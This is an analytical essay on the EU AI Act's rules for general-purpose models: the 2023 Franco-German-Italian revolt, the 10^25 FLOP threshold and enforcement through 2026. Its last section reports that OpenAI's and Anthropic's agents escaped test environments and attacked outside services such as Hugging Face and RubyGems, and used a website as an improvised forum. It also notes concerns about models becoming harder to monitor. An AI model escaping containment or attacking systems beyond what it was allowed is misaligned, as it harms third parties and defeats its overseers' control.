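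France first reacted publicly on the Saturday, with a message unrelated to the Act. Its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote on X that Altman, "his team and their talents" were welcome in France, according to Reuters' *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman welcome in France, minister says* (2023). Barrot's government was opposing binding rules for models at the time, and he evidently saw the crisis as a chance to recruit.

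Supporters of binding rules treated Altman's ouster as an argument for regulation. Benifei told Reuters that it showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (*Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023). Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, said that the lack of transparency and the "dependence on a few influential companies" underlined the need for regulation. Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, wrote that companies could not be trusted to regulate AI when their own internal governance could be "deeply conflicted".

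When Benifei spoke, Altman was due to join Microsoft. On 22 November Altman returned to OpenAI, after employees had threatened to resign en masse, and three of the four board members who had dismissed him lost their seats. His return arguably helped Benifei's case more than the dismissal had. OpenAI had given a non-profit board control over its commercial arm so that the mission would come before profit, but the board could not enforce its most important decision. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023), published on 21 November, had already said that the idealistic model appeared to have lost. *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, made the link to the Act explicit, warning that leadership disputes at large AI companies could feed a race towards more powerful systems.

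The argument has limits. The non-paper proposed compulsory model cards and a public authority that could examine them, so it did not rely on chief executives' personal promises. Article 28b also would not have prevented the dismissal, because it regulated models rather than corporate governance. The affair does show that a company's voluntary commitments can depend on who runs it, which is a reason to make them enforceable. Van Huffelen's point about dependence is less decisive, because France and Germany could use the same fact to argue for sparing European developers.

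Defenders of self-regulation do not seem to have answered Benifei directly, and there is no evidence that the affair changed any government's position. The Netherlands was not among the three countries, and Parliament had wanted binding duties since June. Some governments seemed more flexible on 1 December, but by then the Commission had proposed a compromise text and Spain had only a month left in the presidency, either of which is a more likely cause than the affair.

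### American lobbying or European industrial policy

People already disagreed about who had caused the revolt while it was happening. During the final talks, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called the shift by France, Germany and Italy "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" and cited visits to Europe by the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. In a TIME article, Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, urged lawmakers to ignore fearmongering by "Big Tech and its newest allies", apparently meaning the European start-ups and their supporters.

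By March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory had changed its emphasis, writing that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". It also cited the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that many people involved in the Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. The American companies had not stopped lobbying altogether, as the trade associations' statement of 27 November shows.

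The timing supports the later account. Altman made his tour in May, and lobbyists' meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July. The Commission still suggested tiers in October, and the Council seemed ready to accept them on 24 October. American lobbying alone does not explain why three governments then came out against them within about two weeks. After the three countries' October meeting on industrial cooperation, Habeck had called for "innovation-friendly regulation", a phrase close to the non-paper's title.

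The content of the non-paper supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Microsoft and Google had long made its argument that risk lies in applications, and its codes of conduct resembled what Google wanted for advanced models. But the three governments rejected the two-tier approach that Microsoft could accept, and justified their plan by the need for European competitors. Meyer thought at the time that their motives were "a lot closer to home" than any wish to help American firms.

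European industry did not need American prompting to oppose heavy regulation of foundation models either. About 150 European companies had signed an open letter warning that such regulation would create a productivity gap with the United States. Cédric O and René Obermann, chair of the board of Airbus, were among its initiators.

The two camps also overlapped. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt was a major investor in Mistral and that Hewlett Packard had invested in Aleph Alpha. Still, European industrial policy better explains why these governments revolted when they did. American companies had spent years spreading the arguments that the governments used. OpenAI had helped spread them in 2022, but nothing links OpenAI to the revolt itself.

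### How OpenAI would have fared

Parliament's text would have imposed heavy duties on OpenAI. The most painful might have been the duty to summarize copyrighted training material, because authors were suing the company over such material and a Stanford study found that developers rarely disclosed adequate information about their data.

However, the same duties would have applied to Mistral, which had far less money to meet them. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warned that imposing every obligation in full on every developer would consolidate the dominance of leaders such as OpenAI. Parliament's text would therefore have cost OpenAI a good deal while protecting its position against smaller rivals.

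Spain's tiers would have removed that advantage. GPT-4 would almost certainly have counted as "very capable", while small developers would have had lighter duties. The Future Society, a policy organisation, expected about ten providers in the top tier, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. ChatGPT might also have crossed the separate threshold for widely used systems, but the duties there largely repeated those for GPT-4, so the extra burden would probably have been modest.

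Self-regulation would have been the cheapest option for OpenAI, since it would have required little for GPT-4 beyond a model card. It was lighter than the regime Microsoft had asked for in October, and the governments that proposed it were trying to help OpenAI's European competitors. Its main drawback for OpenAI was uncertainty about whether the EU would add sanctions later.

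## The December deal and the 10^25 threshold

In October Spain had left blank the amount of training computation that would put a model in the upper tier. It proposed a figure on 28 November, in a text for the ambassadors ahead of the final trilogue. By 6 December, when that trilogue began, a new draft had cut the figure to a tenth of that.

### Two drafts, eight days apart

In its note of 28 November, the Council of the EU described the proposed provisions as "only very limited obligations" combined with codes of practice. Both the note and the later draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, follow the Commission's November text in referring to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and reserving the stricter duties for those with "systemic risk".

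| Clause | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers the upper tier | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| Reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU also trigger the upper tier | One of several factors when the Commission designates a model; the 10,000 figure is in brackets |
| Model evaluation | All GPAI models | Upper tier only |
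| Adversarial testing | Documented where a developer does it | Required in the upper tier |
| Energy use | A question to governments about future codes | Reported in the upper tier, documented for all models |
| Marking of AI-generated output | Duty on all model providers | Moved to the Act's general disclosure article |
| Open-source models | A question to governments about an exemption | Largely exempt below the upper tier |
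| Changing the threshold | Implementing acts, on which member states vote | Delegated acts, which the Commission adopts unless Parliament or the Council objects |

The later draft was therefore stricter for the most capable models and lighter for the rest. A developer like Mistral no longer had to evaluate every model by standardised methods, and reaching 10,000 business customers would no longer automatically put its model in the upper tier. The word "cumulative" meant that a developer could not split one long training run into stages and count the compute for each separately.

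It is unclear who proposed the lower number. The December draft does not attribute it to anyone, but it marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so the Commission had written an intermediate version. The November figure matched the one in US President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and probably no model then on the market had reached it. Parliament had the clearest motive to lower the figure, because it had given up uniform duties for all models and needed the upper tier to cover at least some of them. The Commission could have had the same concern.

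### What the number counts

Developers train a language model by passing text through it in small units called tokens and adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

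Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost four times the December threshold but well under half the November one.

OpenAI has not published the corresponding figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large training runs, has estimated the model's total training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is roughly right, GPT-4 was above the December threshold and far below the November one, though it might still have entered the upper tier under the November draft because of its business users.

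Some early press reports, like the European AI Forum's signatories in October, mistook the threshold for a rate of computing instead of a total. *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) described it as 10 trillion trillion "operations per second", and Agence Europe converted it into "10 yottaflops", a measure of computing speed. A computer that performed 10^25 operations per second would complete Llama's training in under four seconds. The law treats a model the same whether a data centre reaches the threshold in about twelve days, at 10^19 operations per second, or in almost four months, at a tenth of that speed.

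### The deal of 8 December

The negotiators settled the rules for models early in the talks. According to Agence Europe, they started at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and had agreed on these rules when they paused at 1 pm the next day. Prohibited practices and national security took up most of Friday 8 December, and the negotiators reached political agreement on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

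Every provider of a GPAI model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to comply;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including rightholders' decisions to opt out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The December deal also required them to report energy use, but the published law covers energy consumption only as part of the technical documentation.

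These duties were lighter than those Spain had outlined in October, which included red-teaming by vetted outsiders and independent compliance checks. Under the deal, Deutsch reported, developers could do the adversarial testing internally. The deal kept the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted but changed their role. A provider must show that it meets its duties, either by following a code of practice or in another way. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whereas the three governments had at first proposed no sanctions.

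As Spain had planned in October, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider can contest. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on grounds such as its performance, the size of its training data or its number of business users. The power to designate models matters at least as much as the power to reject arguments, because a company with an efficient but dangerous model has no reason to volunteer for the upper tier.

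The open-source exemption applies to models whose developers publish the parameters, the architecture and information on how to use them. These developers are exempt from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models in the upper tier. Deutsch reported that Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for AI, said just after the deal that Mistral would probably not have to meet the GPAI rules for now because it was still in the research and development phase. That reason was odd, since Mistral had already released a model. The open-source exemption would have been a better reason, though it could not cover models that Mistral kept closed.

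The member states' ambassadors were due to approve the text in January. They approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, with France, Germany and Italy among those in favour.

### Too high or too low

The European Commission says it chose the 10^25 threshold to capture the most advanced models, meaning those that match or exceed the best capabilities recorded so far. It estimates that training a model of this size costs tens of millions of euros, and says it can move the threshold so that it keeps singling out the most advanced models. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* reports that, at a briefing soon after the deal, officials denied writing the rules with particular companies in mind and left developers to work out whether their models qualified. But experts told Bloomberg that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only existing model that would automatically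 meet the threshold.

Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, thought the 10^25 FLOP threshold was too high. He believed only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it, and he wanted the Commission to lower it to 10^24 FLOP. The lower threshold would also have covered GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, which in his view already showed systemic risks. He called the duties for models below the threshold "toothless" and argued that every developer should have to red-team its model and protect it against cyberattack.

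The German AI Association, which represents more than 400 AI companies, had already opposed using computing power to measure risk. It complained that negotiators had tightened the criterion in the last trilogue, although the industry was moving towards smaller models that need less hardware. It preferred criteria such as the number of business users, but found the law's additional criteria too vague for developers to plan around.

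Hacker and the association disagree partly about what the upper tier is for. Hacker is concerned with absolute danger, because a model that can help someone write malware or plan a chemical attack does not become safe when a competitor releases a better one. The law defines the tier relative to the most advanced models. The November draft justified this on the grounds that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" when a developer releases them. On that view, a capability becomes less worrying as people gain experience with it, and the threshold should rise over time. Hacker's proposal therefore needed a different definition of the upper tier as well as a lower threshold.

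Computing power has advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. More computation has also generally produced more capable models, and training at this scale costs too much for a small company to cross the threshold by accident. The association preferred user numbers, but as Google had noted, nobody knows these before release. They would also bring in popular models with modest capabilities.

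The threshold's main weakness, which Google had raised in 2023, is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The threshold also does not count computing power used after training, and models that reason at length before answering use much of theirs then. As time passes, a fixed number therefore catches older or mediocre models that are no longer near the frontier and misses efficient models that are near it.

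A crude threshold is still defensible if its main effect is to make developers examine their models. The December compromise also let the Commission correct errors, if it chose to act, by accepting a provider's objection, designating a model that falls below the threshold, or changing the threshold itself.

### The threshold since 2025

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a much lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The 10^25 threshold for the upper tier is a hundred times higher.

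By then France and Germany were pushing to raise the upper threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025. It preferred to handle the question separately from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law, since it could change the threshold on its own by delegated act.

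The French and German governments, which had rejected tiers altogether in November 2023, were now arguing about who belonged in the upper tier. Their motive was much the same, but the case for updating the threshold had become stronger, because a threshold that only GPT-4 certainly met in December 2023 was within reach of many developers two years later, including European ones.

Seven months after the planned briefing, the Commission still had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (April 2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, but there is no sign that the Commission has changed the threshold.

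Delay also has drawbacks. If dozens of models count as the most advanced, the AI Office has to spread its attention over many that are not, and companies with ordinary models have to pay for risk assessments designed for frontier models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would address that, but it would do nothing about efficient models below the threshold, and some of the models it removed from the upper tier could still be dangerous in Hacker's sense. The Commission would have to designate such models individually. It is supposed to publish a list of all models in the upper tier, but it does not appear to have published one that names any.

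### OpenAI under the law

The duties for GPAI models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI and Mistral signed the code of practice that summer. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the upper tier, and OpenAI has since reported an incident to the AI Office, as providers in that tier must. The company seems to accept that its leading models belong there, whether or not the Commission has formally designated one.

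The AI Office could not impose penalties for the first year. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, found its approach then very cooperative. The office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

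The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers in the upper tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said it wanted to know how laboratories prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets another one and then risks a fine.

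By then the Commission had a particular reason to be interested in OpenAI. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It reported that incident to the AI Office. In September independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on this. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

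That does not establish a breach. Providers must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv inferred that the company reads the reporting duty narrowly. A narrow reading is convenient for a provider, and it leaves the regulator to learn of borderline cases from outsiders, as happened here.

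dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. It asked both companies for more information in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the new questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

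On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Each company could be fined up to 3% of its annual sales.

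It is uncertain whether the law covers these incidents, because the models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The 2023 drafts differed on this point. Spain's November text excluded research, development and prototyping before a model's release. The December draft dropped that exclusion from the definition and required upper-tier providers to assess risks arising from a model's "development" as well as its use. The published law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but it keeps "development" in the duty to assess systemic risks.

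OpenAI could rely on the exclusion if the agents ran on models that it had not yet released. The Commission could answer that the duty would require almost nothing if it did not cover the laboratory, where providers develop their models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is easier to make about a model that OpenAI had already released, or later sold in Europe, than about one it never released.
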